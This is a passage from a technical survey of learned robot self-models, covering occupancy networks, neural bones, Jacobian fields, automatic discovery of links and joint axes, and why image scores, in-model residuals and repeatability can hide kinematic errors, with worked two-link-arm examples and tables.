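The predicted pixel value is the sum of the opacities along the line, each reduced by whatever lies in front of it. A second output, for visibility, adjusts each contribution to the camera's viewpoint. If three points have opacities of 0, 0.9 and 0.9, the pixel's value is 0 + 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so it almost certainly shows the robot. The order 0.9, 0, 0.9 also gives 0.99. A single silhouette therefore gives little information about how far away the arm is, and the network has to learn depth from the many other poses and headings in the data.

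The researchers scored the model by dividing the area where the predicted and true silhouettes overlap by the total area they cover together. The score was 0.902, so if the two silhouettes are the same size, each covers about 95% of the other. A model trained on perfectly labelled masks also scored 0.902.

The researchers then spoiled the training data on purpose by replacing some of the robot's masks with the other body's:

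| Correct masks | Overlap score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.902 |
| 90% | 0.867 |
| 80% | 0.770 |
| 70% | 0.716 |
| 60% | 0.522 |
| 50% | 0.107 |

With mild corruption, the learned shape was still recognizably the robot, but "ghost occupancy" began to appear around where the other body had been. With heavier corruption, the shape became diffuse, and eventually the boundary between the two bodies broke down.

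This test is useful because the researchers knew the cause of every ghost. Someone who had only the finished network would see a faint extra volume beside the robot. They might suspect a mislabelled bystander, but they would need the training images to rule out a bad outline or a badly calibrated camera. The score of 0.867 would not identify the cause either, and it might look respectable without a better model for comparison.

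For the night-light task, the researchers trained a separate occupancy model of the left hand, since the whole-body model did not distinguish the hand from the rest of the body. They computed the hand's position as a density-weighted average of the sampled points. The hand came within 100 mm of the light, the allowed tolerance, in 44 of 50 trials, and the average closest distance was 51.3 mm. That tolerance is more than half the hand's length. In a harder task, the arm had to reach the light through a round hole in a board, and 10 of 14 attempts succeeded.

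### Ellipsoids and learned bones

In *Self-Modeling Robots by Photographing*, Hu, Yu and Tan (2024) used a different representation that shows people more about the body's parts. They modelled the arm's appearance with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, coloured, partly transparent ellipsoids. The ellipsoids come from ordinary photographs of the arm in a single pose, without depth measurements. Software then sorts them into clusters, which the paper calls neural bones. A network takes the joint angles and outputs a rotation and a shift for each bone, and the ellipsoids move with the bones.

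An ellipsoid can follow several bones at once. If w is its weight for a bone, p the bone's centre, R the rotation and t the shift, an ellipsoid at μ moves to

μ′ = Σ w [R(μ − p) + p + t]

The sum runs over all the bones, with weights that add up to 1, and this averaging can distort a rigid body. Suppose an ellipsoid is 20 mm beyond the elbow of the two-link arm and follows the upper arm and the forearm equally. When the elbow turns from 0 to 90 degrees, the upper arm's contribution leaves the ellipsoid at (0.42, 0) and the forearm's moves it to (0.40, 0.02). The average is (0.41, 0.01), which is 14 mm from the elbow instead of 20 mm. No part of the real arm moves closer to the elbow as it bends. Training discourages such distortions by penalizing changes in the distances between neighbouring ellipsoids, but it does not rule them out.

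The bones do make the model easier to read, though. A person can colour each bone differently to see which part of the arm it moves. They can also choose a bone and have the robot reach with that part without further training, whereas Chen's group had to train extra layers to locate the hand.

A learned bone does not have to correspond to one of the robot's links. The researchers set the number of bones in advance. They used eight bones for a simulated arm with seven joints, and seven bones for a real arm with four joints, because the real arm's large base needed several. The method does not require the bones to connect at hinges. Chen and Tan note that visual self-models typically do not expose joint axes, and that the image hardly changes when a nearly symmetrical link turns about its own centre line.

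One of the group's own examples shows how this limits what people can infer from appearance. The group used the model to estimate the simulated arm's joint angles from two images. The drawing at the estimated angles matched the images, yet the estimate was off by about 4.5 degrees for the sixth joint and by more than 2 degrees for two others. The search for a broken motor also relied on joint angles inferred from appearance. It worked for a joint stuck far from its commanded position, but a difference of a few degrees could easily come from the method rather than the motor.

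### How each point moves

Occupancy models and neural bones represent where the body is at given joint angles. In *Controlling diverse robots by inferring Jacobian fields with deep networks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict how the body will move. The network takes one camera image and any point in space, and outputs a small matrix, the Jacobian, for that point. Multiplying this matrix by a small change in the motor commands gives the point's predicted movement. The network uses no joint readings, so it also works for soft robots that have no joints.

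For training, the robot carried out random commands for two to three hours in front of 12 cameras. The network received an image from one camera and predicted the motion that a second camera would record. The loss compared this prediction with the motion in the second camera's video.

In the two-link arm with the elbow at 90 degrees, a perfect Jacobian field would contain these values, in metres of movement in x and y per radian:

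| Point | First joint | Elbow |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the upper arm, (0.20, 0) | (0, 0.20) | (0, 0) |
| Middle of the forearm, (0.40, 0.15) | (−0.15, 0.40) | (−0.15, 0) |
| Tip, (0.40, 0.30) | (−0.30, 0.40) | (−0.30, 0) |

The zeros show that the elbow motor does not move the upper arm. Li's group drew this kind of information as a map with one colour for each motor command. The colours appeared on the correct parts of their robots, although nobody had specified which motor drives which part.

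Besides viewing the field as a colour map, people can use it on a rigid arm to find a joint's position and check the model for consistency, although they have to do the calculation themselves and repeat it in other poses. When a hinge at (a, b) turns, a point at (x, y) moves by (b − y, x − a) per radian. For the middle of the forearm, the elbow's entry of (−0.15, 0) gives a = 0.40 and b = 0, which is the elbow's actual position. The tip gives the same answer. If a learned field had −0.14 instead of −0.15, the hinge position calculated from the middle of the forearm would be 10 mm away from the one calculated from the tip, which is impossible for a rigid forearm on a single hinge.

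For a robot hand with 16 joints, the group compared the learned field with one calculated from an engineer's model. After they aligned the two, the predicted directions differed by 7 degrees on average. An error of that size would push a 10 mm movement about 1.2 mm sideways. This comparison is more informative about the field than the group's control results, such as fingertip errors below 4 mm, because the controller could use camera feedback to correct errors as the hand moved.

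The colours can also leave out things that matter. The method assumes slow movement, so the field does not describe how an arm swings or vibrates. The method also has to infer everything from the image. Li's group give the example of a walking robot. If the image does not show whether the robot's foot is touching the ground, the field cannot predict what moving the leg will do.

### Does a picture make the model interpretable?

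Chen and colleagues list interpretability among their model's advantages because people can see at once which part of the learned body does not match the actual one. The claim holds for finding such mismatches. A mesh learned from scans may even show the robot's outline better than the crude cylinders in many URDF files, and it is far easier to understand than a megabyte of network weights.

A picture shows the model at only one set of joint angles, so it can mislead someone who treats it as a view of the whole model. Drawing Chen's four-joint arm at every combination of angles in 10-degree steps would take 36⁴, or about 1.7 million, pictures. At 2.4 seconds each, that would take 47 days. For the G1's 29 joints, even two settings per joint would make more than 500 million combinations. In practice, people look at a sample of poses and hope that the network behaves similarly in between. With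 a URDF file, by contrast, they can check the forearm's length once for all poses.

The picture also depends on how someone draws it. The G1 researchers turned their density field into a visible body by keeping only points above a threshold. A lower threshold makes the limbs thicker and can reveal faint ghosts that a higher one would hide.

Some assumptions would not show up in the drawings at any threshold. Chen's network learned positions relative to a calibrated set of cameras, so its drawings are accurate only if the arm's base has not moved. If someone bumps the table and moves the base by 20 mm, every drawing will still show a normal-looking arm, 20 mm from the actual one.

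An inspector may find some of these conditions in the code and settings around the network. The G1 study uses no model of the robot's joints, but its researchers entered the camera's calibration by hand and grouped the joints into a torso, two arms and two legs. They also included an offset of 0.457 m because the robot stood that far to the left of the scene's centre. An inspector can read these settings and check the offset with a tape measure.

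## Can a robot learn a body model that people can read?

A person has to draw the arm in two poses and work out which points stayed still to find the elbow in an occupancy network. Several research groups have written software that automates this kind of work and outputs the robot's links and joints. This is harder than calibration because the software may also have to work out how many links there are and which ones connect.

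### Finding the structure with one camera

Sturm, Plagemann and Burgard (2009), in *Body Schema Learning for Robotic Manipulators from Visual Self-Perception*, attached seven printed markers to a robot arm and filmed it with a single camera two metres away while it moved at random. Software estimated the position and orientation of each visible marker. The system had the commanded joint angles but did not use the joint sensors.

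For each pair of markers and each set of motors, a local model uses those motors' commanded angles to predict where one marker is relative to the other. Seven markers and two motors give 21 × 4 = 84 possible local models, and six motors would give 1,344. The software discards any whose predictions are too inaccurate.

Some useless models survive this test. In the two-link arm, the elbow angle alone determines where the forearm is relative to the upper arm. A model that uses both the elbow and the first joint can predict equally well, since it can learn to ignore the first joint. The scoring rule therefore penalizes extra motors:

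log q = log(1/ε) − C log(1/θ)

Here ε is the average prediction error, C is the number of motors and θ is the largest error allowed. If θ is 0.1 and both models have an error of 0.05, the elbow-only model scores 0.69 and the two-motor model scores −1.61. The software then picks the set of six local models that connects all seven markers with the best total score. A person can draw the result as a tree and see which parts are attached to each other and which motor moves each part.

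The local models are harder to read. Each one is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits smooth curves to noisy examples. It uses the commanded angles to predict the twelve numbers of a transform (nine for rotation, three for the shift), none of which is an axis or a link length. If a marker is halfway along the two-link arm's forearm, the learned curve should be part of a circle of radius 0.15 m around the elbow. A person could find the elbow by fitting a circle to the curve, but the method does not force the curve to be circular.

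The group tested learning from scratch on an arm with two joints. After about 15 examples, the model predicted positions more accurately than the camera measured them. That standard was low, because the camera's noise had a standard deviation of 44 mm. The arm missed its targets by about 50 mm on average. The tests on a six-joint arm started from a model that people had calibrated by hand, so they do not show that the method can discover a longer chain. When the group blocked one joint of that arm, a single new local model reduced the error to about 51 mm, compared with 37 mm before the fault. The software could keep the other local models, which is an advantage of modeling the body in pieces.

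### Motion sensors on the links

Díaz Ledezma and Haddadin (2023), in *Machine learning-driven self-discovery of the robot body morphology*, did without cameras. Their software received the robot's own sensor signals without being told how they were organized. It calculated the mutual information between signals, which measures how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

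The value is zero if two signals are independent. The software arranges these values in a graph and looks for pairs of signals whose relationship fits the basic equations of moving links. It uses these pairs to infer which links connect, and then where each joint is and which way its axis points. The paper reports correct results for a robot arm, a six-legged robot and a humanoid.

The physics of an inertial measurement unit (IMU), a sensor for turning rate and acceleration, shows why this can work. Two IMUs on the same rigid link turn at the same rate. If a hinge separates them, their turning rates differ by the motion of that hinge alone:

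ω_forearm = ω_upper arm + (elbow speed) × (direction of elbow axis)

Suppose the first joint of the two-link arm turns at 1 radian per second and the elbow at 2. The IMU on the upper arm measures 1 and the IMU on the forearm measures 3, so the difference of 2 matches the elbow's speed. In three dimensions, the difference also points along the elbow's axis. Acceleration gives the distances from the joints to the IMUs. If the upper arm is still and the forearm turns at 2 radians per second, an IMU 0.15 m from the elbow accelerates towards it at 0.15 × 2² = 0.6 m/s². Sato, Makabe and colleagues (2024), in *A Robot Kinematics Model Estimation Using Inertial Sensors*, also used turning rates to estimate how sensor modules on rigid links are oriented relative to one another. They aimed to build robots from parts found where the robots will work.

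Mutual information on its own may be a poor guide to which parts are neighbours. *Robot Body Schema Learning from Full-body Extero/Proprioception Sensors* (2024) tested an earlier information-based method, designed for touch sensors, on IMU data. The method sorted the sensors into almost random groups, which the paper attributes to the highly non-linear relationship between joint angles and IMU signals. Díaz Ledezma and Haddadin's search for relationships that fit the equations of motion should help here.

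### From scans to a URDF file

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AutoURDF*, object that a sensor on every moving part makes the setup much more complex as the number of joints grows. Their software uses only three-dimensional scans of the moving robot, and its output is a URDF file. It works in five steps:

1. The robot moves to random joint angles while a scanner records its whole body as a cloud of points. One sequence has ten frames with 5,000 points each.
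2. The software divides the points of the first frame into small clusters. A neural network works out how each cluster must shift and turn to line up with the next frame, and so on through the sequence. A second network refines the result by aligning the clusters of the first frame directly with each later one.
3. Clusters that move together become one link. To compare two clusters, the software adds up the distance between their positions and the angle between their orientations over all frames.
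4. The software joins all the clusters with the shortest possible network of lines. Wherever a line runs from one link to another, it records a joint. The link that moved least becomes the base.
5. For each joint, the software calculates the axis from the child link's motion relative to its parent. It then merges the scans of each link into a mesh and writes the file.

In the third step, the robot's movements have to vary enough to separate the links. If the first joint of the two-link arm turns by 30 degrees and the elbow by 45, clusters on the upper arm turn by 30 degrees and those on the forearm by 75. If the elbow hardly moves during the recording, both links turn by about the same angle and may end up as one part in the file. Position also matters, because links on different branches can happen to turn by similar angles.

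The group tested the method on eight robots in simulation:

| Robot | Axis position error | Axis direction error | Edits needed to correct the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| WX200 arm | 1.17 mm | 1.13° | 0.33 |
| Franka Panda arm | 3.95 mm | 4.16° | 1.40 |
| UR5e arm | 2.17 mm | 2.88° | 0.60 |
| Bolt, two legs | 4.94 mm | 2.44° | 1.75 |
| Solo8, four legs | 1.61 mm | 1.86° | 0.00 |
| PhantomX, six legs | 2.50 mm | 1.74° | 4.00 |
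| Allegro hand | 3.97 mm | 3.68° | 4.00 |
| OP3 humanoid | 7.37 mm | 7.11° | 6.00 |
| Average | 3.46 mm | 3.13° | 2.26 |

The axis errors come from 50 frames per robot. The last column gives the average number of changes needed to turn the inferred tree of links into the true one, with each tree inferred from ten frames. The method inferred the right structure every time only for Solo8. Two earlier methods did considerably worse, averaging 5.68 and 6.64 changes.

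An average direction error of 3.13 degrees is large for precise work. If the predicted elbow axis of the two-link arm tilted that far along the forearm's direction of swing, a 90-degree turn would put the predicted tip about 16 mm above or below the table plane in which the real tip moves. More data reduces the error, which averaged 6.50 degrees with only ten frames. An engineer would still want to calibrate the file before using it for delicate work.

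The humanoid was the hardest case because the software had trouble separating its parts cleanly, even though the group had fixed some of its joints in place. The group had also fixed some of the Allegro hand's joints and removed the end effectors from two of the arms. The only physical robot was a WX200, and ten noisy frames were enough to produce a working file for it.

The files have no masses or moments of inertia, because the robots touched nothing during recording and the method does not learn forces. The method handles only hinge joints, and only robots whose links form a tree. Since the software receives no motor commands, someone also has to work out which motor drives which joint in the file. But the processing is quick, taking about a minute on one graphics card for the WX200.

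### A line in space for each joint

Chen and Tan start with more information and produce more accurate axes. People tell the software the order in which the joints connect, and it finds a screw axis for each one. For a hinge, this is the line it turns around, given by a direction and a point on the line. For a sliding joint, it is the direction it slides.

All the axes describe the robot in a single reference pose, with every joint at zero. To calculate any other pose, the software uses the product-of-exponentials formula:

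T = exp(ξ₁q₁) · exp(ξ₂q₂) · … · exp(ξₙqₙ)

Each ξ is a matrix that holds one joint's axis, and exp(ξq) is the movement from turning that joint by the angle q. The joint nearest the hand acts first. In the reference pose, the two-link arm lies straight along x, with its joints at (0, 0) and (0.40, 0) and its tip at (0.70, 0). If both joints turn by 90 degrees, turning the elbow moves the tip to (0.40, 0.30), and turning the first joint then moves it to (−0.30, 0.40). The equations for x and y in the first section give the same answer.

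A reader can calculate the length of the upper arm from this list as the distance between the two axes. The software can also compute the Jacobian directly from the list, so it needs no separate model of how the tip moves. Each hinge's column in the Jacobian is the cross product of the axis direction and the vector from the axis to the tip.

The axes come from an external measurement of the end effector while one joint moves at a time. Call the fixed part of the arm before that joint A, and everything after it, including the marker's mounting, B. The measured pose is then

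T(q) = A · exp(ηq) · B

where η is the joint's axis as seen from its own link. Comparing two measurements, at angles a and b, removes B:

T(b) · T(a)⁻¹ = A · exp(ηb) · B · B⁻¹ · exp(−ηa) · A⁻¹ = A · exp(η(b − a)) · A⁻¹

What remains is a rotation about one line, so it doesn't matter how long the rest of the arm is or where on the hand the marker sits. A point p on the line does not move, and if R is the measured rotation and t the measured shift, it satisfies

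(I − R) p = t, with t = (position at b) − R · (position at a)

If only the elbow turns, from 0 to 90 degrees, a marker on the tip moves from (0.70, 0) to (0.40, 0.30). This gives t = (0.40, −0.40) and p = (0.40, 0), the position of the elbow. A marker 0.05 m to the side of the tip moves from (0.70, 0.05) to (0.35, 0.30), which gives the same t. But if both joints turn by 45 degrees, the calculation gives p = (0.20, 0.083), a point beside the upper arm where there is no joint.

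Chen and Tan recorded between 6 and 25 poses per joint and combined them by least squares. On a simulated Panda, the axes were off by 0.045 degrees and 0.42 mm on average, compared with 4.16 degrees and 3.95 mm for AutoURDF on the same type of arm. But the simulator gave Chen and Tan's software the end effector's pose directly, while AutoURDF had to infer everything from point clouds.

The model also shows the robot's appearance, using the same kind of coloured ellipsoids as the neural bones in the previous section. Each ellipsoid belongs to exactly one link and moves rigidly with it, so averaging between links cannot squash the arm at the elbow. The software assigns ellipsoids to links based on which ones move when a single joint turns. The visible parts don't always match the joints. For a simulated four-legged robot, the researchers merged the hips into the thighs, so the model has twelve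 joints but only nine visible parts. The images also don't give accurate axes, as the comparison with axes from measured movements showed.

### Results on a real arm

For the physical test, Chen and Tan attached a 38 mm printed marker to the end effector of a six-joint JAKA arm and measured the marker's position with an external camera. They compared their self-model with the manufacturer's model.

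| Test | Self-model | Manufacturer's model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the marker's position, 15 configurations | 6.4 mm | 11.7 mm |
| Targets with a usable solution | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Reaching without feedback, 12 shared targets | 6.0 mm | 4.8 mm |
| Reaching before and after marker feedback, 14 targets | 6.2 mm, then 4.3 mm | Not tested |

All the distances are medians. In the prediction test, the self-model was more accurate than the manufacturer's model at 13 of the 15 configurations. The paper calls that model a "calibrated nominal" baseline, but the calibration covered only where the robot stood relative to the camera and where the marker sat on the tool, not the link lengths or joint axes. Fitting those too, as in the two-link example, might have closed much of the gap in accuracy.

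The measurements could also make the self-model look more accurate than it is. Its axes came from the same marker system that was later used to test it, so any consistent error in that system might have become part of the axes. According to the paper, its error figures include marker and alignment errors. In a separate simulation with a seven-joint arm, marker noise of 2 mm and 0.5 degrees was enough to produce an error of about 6 mm, so much of the 6.4 mm error on the real arm may be due to the marker.

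The self-model no longer did better in the reaching test. Each model calculated joint angles for the target, and the arm moved there without using camera measurements to correct itself. The manufacturer's model came closer on the 12 targets that both could attempt. This is weak evidence that it is better for reaching, because the two models used different solvers and the comparison leaves out two targets that only the self-model could solve. If the manufacturer's model failed on those two because its geometry was poor, leaving them out makes it look better. The difference of 1.2 mm is also small for 12 attempts, all with joints within 20 degrees of zero. Still, the experiment gives no reason to expect that replacing the manufacturer's model would make this arm reach more accurately.

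### What people still supply

None of these methods starts from nothing, and the input that one avoids tends to reappear in another form.

| Method | Which joint follows which | Camera calibration | Masks | Markers or sensors on the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sturm and colleagues | Learned | One fixed camera, whose place in the room is not needed | None | Seven markers |
| Díaz Ledezma and Haddadin | Learned | No camera | None | Motion sensors on each moving part |
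| Lin and colleagues | Learned | Scans of the whole body in a shared frame | None, but the scans contain only the robot | None |
| Chen and Tan | Supplied | Lens properties and positions of all cameras | The robot's outline in every image | One marker on the real arm's end effector |

Sturm and colleagues decided which parts the software could find when they placed the markers. Without a marker beyond the wrist, the learned tree has no hand. Lin and colleagues do not need markers, but their scans must not include the table or a bystander. Chen and Tan used a segmentation program to outline the real arm. They also needed a separate mask for one nearly symmetrical link of the simulated Panda, and an operator had to describe that link's appearance to the program.

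Supplying the joint order is easy for an arm, whose joints follow one another. Having to supply it is a bigger drawback when the robot's structure is uncertain, for instance after someone has rebuilt a modular robot. Chen and Tan's method could then fit axes to the wrong order, whereas the other three methods might find the right one.

### Readable joints or a flexible body

People can repair an explicit learned model one entry at a time, as they can a URDF file. An engineer who suspects an error in the JAKA's fourth joint can move that joint alone, record a few marker poses and replace its axis in the model. They can also compare the distance between two learned axes with the design drawings. The occupancy network of Chen and colleagues can't be repaired this way because it has no individual axis to replace.

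An explicit model also depends on the body fitting its assumptions. A learned list of joint axes, like a URDF file, assumes rigid links. If the forearm sags under a load, the calculation still returns an axis that looks ordinary, and an engineer would notice the problem only by checking how badly the measurements fit it. Closed chains, whose links form loops, are also difficult. Chen and Tan leave them to future work, along with continuum robots, which bend along their whole length.

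Jacobian fields can describe soft robots without any of these categories, but they give an engineer no axis or length to correct. The older method of Sturm and colleagues is in between. Its curves do not have to be circles, so they could follow a sliding joint or a forearm that sags the same way in every repetition. A person reading the model could see which motor moves the forearm, but not how long the forearm is.

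## How can one tell whether a learned self-model is accurate?

The research groups in the last two sections all published accuracy figures for their self-models, but they measured different things. Some compared pictures of the robot, some compared shapes, and some measured where the hand ended up. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so readers need to know which errors each measure can miss.

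### Comparing pictures and shapes

The usual score for pictures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). Software draws the modelled robot from the camera's viewpoint, compares the drawing with the camera image pixel by pixel, and averages the squared differences in colour. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and E is the average, then

PSNR = −10 log₁₀ E

The score is measured in decibels (dB), and higher is better. Chen and Tan's model of the simulated Panda arm averages 31.8 dB, or a typical error of about 2.6% of full brightness.

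PSNR is based on the average error across the whole image, so it can hide errors in small but important parts. Chen and Tan drew the Panda in 4,000 configurations, once with the gripper at its recorded opening and once with it closed. Each finger could be up to 40 mm from its closed position, yet drawing the gripper correctly raised the PSNR of the full image by only 0.069 dB on average.

Silhouette overlap, the score used for the G1 humanoid, changes a lot with some errors and hardly at all with others. Suppose a camera 2 m above the two-link arm films the forearm, which is 300 mm long and 40 mm wide.

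| Error in the modelled forearm | Overlap score |
|---|---|
| 10 mm too far to one side | 0.60 |
| 10 mm too long | 0.97 |
| 10 mm too close to the camera | 0.99 |
| Turned by 90° about its own length | 1.00 |

A second camera at the side would reveal the wrong height. But if the forearm is a plain cylinder, no outline can show that it has rotated about its long axis. The Chamfer distance can't detect this rotation either and, as in the earlier forearm example, barely changes when a link is 10 mm too long. It can detect a wrong height, though, because it compares surfaces in three dimensions.

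These scores are still useful for detecting a missing gripper or a misplaced link. But a planner that has to keep the whole arm clear of obstacles also needs an accurate model of the arm's shape, and measuring the hand alone cannot confirm that the shape is right.

### Measuring the hand, the axes and the finished movement

End-effector position error is the distance between the predicted and measured positions of the hand. It is directly relevant to reaching, but it tests only one point on the robot. The predicted elbow position could still be wrong, and errors in two lengths can cancel out in some poses. The measure also ignores orientation. If the hand is in the right place but tilted 2 degrees from the prediction, the tip of a 150 mm tool will be about 5 mm off.

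Joint-axis error compares each joint's learned axis with its true axis. It needs both the angle between the two axes and the shortest distance between them, because axes that cross are zero distance apart even if they point in different directions. People rarely know a physical robot's true axes, so this measure is mostly useful in simulation. An average over the joints also doesn't account for each joint's distance from the tip. An error of 0.1 degrees at a shoulder 0.70 m from the tip moves the predicted tip by 1.2 mm, but the same error at a wrist 0.10 m from the tip moves it by 0.2 mm.

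Error after execution, the distance between the target and where the hand arrives, is usually what the robot's owner cares about. It includes errors from sagging links, motors that stop short and the solver that chose the joint angles, so a large error doesn't necessarily mean that the self-model is wrong. The test should first run without camera feedback, because feedback could hide a bad model.

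People sometimes report the in-model residual, which is much less informative. It is the distance between the target and the position that the model predicts for the chosen joint angles. Suppose the two-link arm's model records the 0.30 m forearm as 0.31 m, and the target is at (0.40, 0.31). The solver sets the first joint to 0 and the elbow to 90 degrees. The model predicts that the tip is on the target, so the residual is zero, but the real tip stops at (0.40, 0.30), 10 mm short.

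*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for checking robot behaviour, similarly argues that signals a model itself computes describe the model and are only indirectly connected to performance on the task.

### Accuracy and repeatability

ISO's *Manipulating industrial robots* (1998), the standard usually called ISO 9283, distinguishes a robot's accuracy from its repeatability. In both tests, the robot moves to the same commanded pose many times from the same direction. Hexagon's *ISO 9283 Summary*, by a maker of measuring equipment, gives the formulas for position:

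accuracy = distance from the commanded position to the average position reached

repeatability = l̄ + 3S

Here l̄ is the average distance of the visits from their own average position, and S is the standard deviation of those distances. A smaller value is better for both. The full test uses 30 visits to each of five points in a cube.

Suppose the two-link arm with the wrong forearm length makes four visits to (0.40, 0.31). The average of the four landing points is 10 mm short of the target, so the accuracy is 10 mm. One visit lands 0.1 mm to the left of that average, one 0.1 mm to the right, one 0.1 mm in front and one 0.1 mm behind. All four are the same distance from the average, so S is zero and the repeatability is 0.1 mm.

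Good repeatability isn't evidence of a good self-model, because a wrong length in the model shifts every visit to a given position by the same amount. Accuracy does depend on the model. The Standardization Administration of China's *Industrial robots* (2013), a direct translation of the ISO standard, lists differences between a robot's actual dimensions and those in its controller's model among the causes of error.

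A published accuracy figure may not show whether a robot's self-model is accurate, because the standard lets people "teach" a pose by moving the robot there and recording it. The robot can then return to the pose by repeating the recorded joint readings, which doesn't require correct link lengths. An ABB product manual on ManualsLib, for example, defines accuracy as the difference between the taught position and the average position reached. To test a self-model, engineers should enter the target as coordinates, so they also need to know where the measuring device is relative to the robot's base.

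The standard also includes a test in which the robot approaches the same pose from three perpendicular directions, which would reveal loose gears like those in the earlier elbow example. The accuracy and repeatability tests use the full rated load, so their results reflect some of the bending that an empty gripper would not cause.

### Two models that differ only in their axes

Chen and Tan tested directly whether good pictures imply accurate movement, using the two versions of their simulated Panda arm mentioned in the first section. The versions differed only in their joint axes and were tested with the same cameras and poses.

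| Measure | Axes from images | Axes from measured movements |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in axis direction | 0.459° | 0.045° |
| Average distance from the true axis | 7.48 mm | 0.42 mm |
| PSNR on a white background | | 0.55 dB higher |
| PSNR on a black background | 0.19 dB higher | |
| Error in predicted end-effector position | 34.19 mm | 2.49 mm |
| In-model residual when reaching | About 0.03 mm | About 0.03 mm |
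| Error after executing the reach | 7.636 mm | 2.280 mm |

On the white background, the 0.55 dB gap means that the version with axes from images had less than 15% more squared pixel error, but its end-effector error was 13.7 times as large.

The black background reversed the ranking without changing either model. One likely reason is that the background affects the size of errors around the robot's outline. If a model leaves out a pale pixel with a value of 0.9, the background shows through, and the squared error is 0.01 on white but 0.81 on black. Someone choosing between the two models by PSNR could pick the wrong one because of the background colour.

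The picture comparison also slightly favoured the axes derived from images, because the researchers had used those axes to refine the assignment of ellipsoids to links before substituting the measured ones.

In the reaching test, the solver found commands that put both models' predicted end effectors almost exactly at 200 targets. When the simulated arm carried out the commands, the version with axes from images did worse at every target. Its average miss of 7.6 mm was much smaller than its 34 mm prediction error, probably because the tests used different poses. The prediction test sampled the arm's whole joint range, while the reaching targets were all in a box measuring 25 by 50 by 35 cm.

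The choice of solver also mattered. With a different solver and the same 200 targets, the version with axes from images missed by 30.7 mm on average, and the other by 3.2 mm. The in-model residuals were about 2.3 mm for both. A seven-joint arm can reach one point in many postures, so the second solver may have returned postures where the axis errors had a larger effect.

The difference would have been almost invisible from the success rate alone. The task allowed an error of 40 mm, and both versions picked up and placed a ball in all 50 trials, even though the average placement error was 19.16 mm with the axes from images and 3.21 mm with the measured axes.

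The researchers made a similar comparison on Laikago, a simulated four-legged robot with twelve joints. The version with axes from images had the smaller in-model residual, but its median foot error while walking was 79.15 mm, compared with 8.35 mm for the version with measured axes. With the axes from images, the robot travelled 152 mm and tilted by up to 11.8 degrees, compared with 250 mm and 1.1 degrees with the measured axes. The measured axes gave smaller foot errors, longer distances and less tilt in all 16 combinations of friction and motor strength tested.

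The group then compared how well the simulator's true axes and the axes estimated from images matched the images, keeping everything else fixed. For three of the twelve joints, all in the calves, the estimated axes were wrong but matched the images better than the true ones. For the four hip joints, the scores differed by only a few parts in ten thousand. Fitting these images more closely could therefore move the calf axes further from their true positions.

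These comparisons, all in simulation on one arm and one quadruped, show that a self-model can have a good image score and a tiny in-model residual but still make a large error in movement. Detecting that error requires an external reference, a measurement that does not come from the self-model. Image scores were not always misleading, since PSNR ranked the Panda models correctly on white.

### Choosing an external reference

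A printed marker and a calibrated camera may be enough to measure errors of several millimetres, but smaller errors require an instrument such as a laser tracker, which follows a reflector on the robot. According to the Standardization Administration of China, measurement uncertainty must not exceed 25% of the quantity under test, so checking a 6 mm error requires a reference with an uncertainty of no more than 1.5 mm.

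The rule is much harder to meet for repeatability. *A Unified Calibration Framework for High-Accuracy Articulated Robot Kinematics* (2026) describes tests of a KUKA arm with a stated repeatability of 0.06 mm, which would require an uncertainty of 0.015 mm. The laser tracker's maximum permissible error at the distance used was about 0.03 mm along each axis. Its typical error may have been smaller, but the specification alone does not show that it met the rule. The tracker would be easily accurate enough to check a learned model with errors of several millimetres.

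Engineers also have to align the reference's coordinate frame with the robot's, and ISO does not allow them to use the test poses for this. An alignment fitted to the test poses would make the remaining errors look smaller there than they would at other poses. Chen and Tan followed this principle on their real arm, using 20 configurations to align the frames and another 15 to test predictions.

Two good instruments can give different estimates of the same error. *Efficiently Improving and Quantifying Robot Accuracy In Situ* (2019) estimated constant errors in an arm's seven joint readings, once with motion-capture cameras and once with a laser tracker. The two estimates agreed to within 0.014 degrees for five joints and differed by 0.069 degrees for the first joint. For the last joint, the cameras gave 0.936 degrees and the tracker gave 1.262, a gap about seven times the combined standard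 deviation of the two estimates.

It is probably not a coincidence that these were the arm's first and last joints, because a small rotation of the measuring frame can look like an error in the first joint, and a rotated marker on the hand can look like an error in the last. Measuring a few poses with a second instrument can help catch this kind of mistake.

### When the data cannot determine the model

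A model can match every measurement perfectly and still have the wrong numbers. Whether the data can determine a number is called its identifiability.

Suppose an engineer wants to find both lengths of the two-link arm and a constant offset in each joint reading, o1 and o2. The elbow stays locked at a reading of 90 degrees while the first joint turns. The tip then moves around a circle, and the data contain only two quantities, the circle's radius R and the tip's direction φ when the first joint reads zero:

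R = √(l1² + l2² + 2 l1 l2 cos(q2 + o2))

φ = o1 + atan2(l2 sin(q2 + o2), l1 + l2 cos(q2 + o2))

The function atan2(y, x) gives the direction of the point (x, y). Two quantities cannot determine four unknowns. All three models below have no elbow offset, a radius of 0.50 m and a direction of 36.9 degrees:

| Model | First link | Second link | First joint offset | Tip error, elbow locked | Tip error, arm straight |
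|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True arm | 0.400 m | 0.300 m | 0° | 0 mm | 0 mm |
| Slightly wrong | 0.410 m | 0.286 m | 1.95° | 0 mm | 24 mm |
| Lengths swapped | 0.300 m | 0.400 m | −16.26° | 0 mm | 198 mm |

If the measurements were perfect, one extra elbow angle would be enough to reveal the wrong models, because the elbow's position can be calculated from the tip's rotation about it. Even a thousand more poses with the elbow locked would not reveal them. Real measurements have errors, so the elbow should turn a long way. If one tip measurement is off by 1 mm, the calculated elbow position is off by about 11 mm after a 5-degree turn but 0.7 mm after a 90-degree turn.

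Engineers can detect this problem with the identification Jacobian, the matrix J from the calibration formula, which shows how each number in the model affects the predicted measurements. *Automatic self-contained calibration of an industrial dual-arm robot with cameras* (2020) notes that if the column for a number contains only zeros, the data cannot identify that number. The locked elbow is less obvious because none of J's four columns is zero. Only two of them are independent, though, so J has rank 2 instead of 4.

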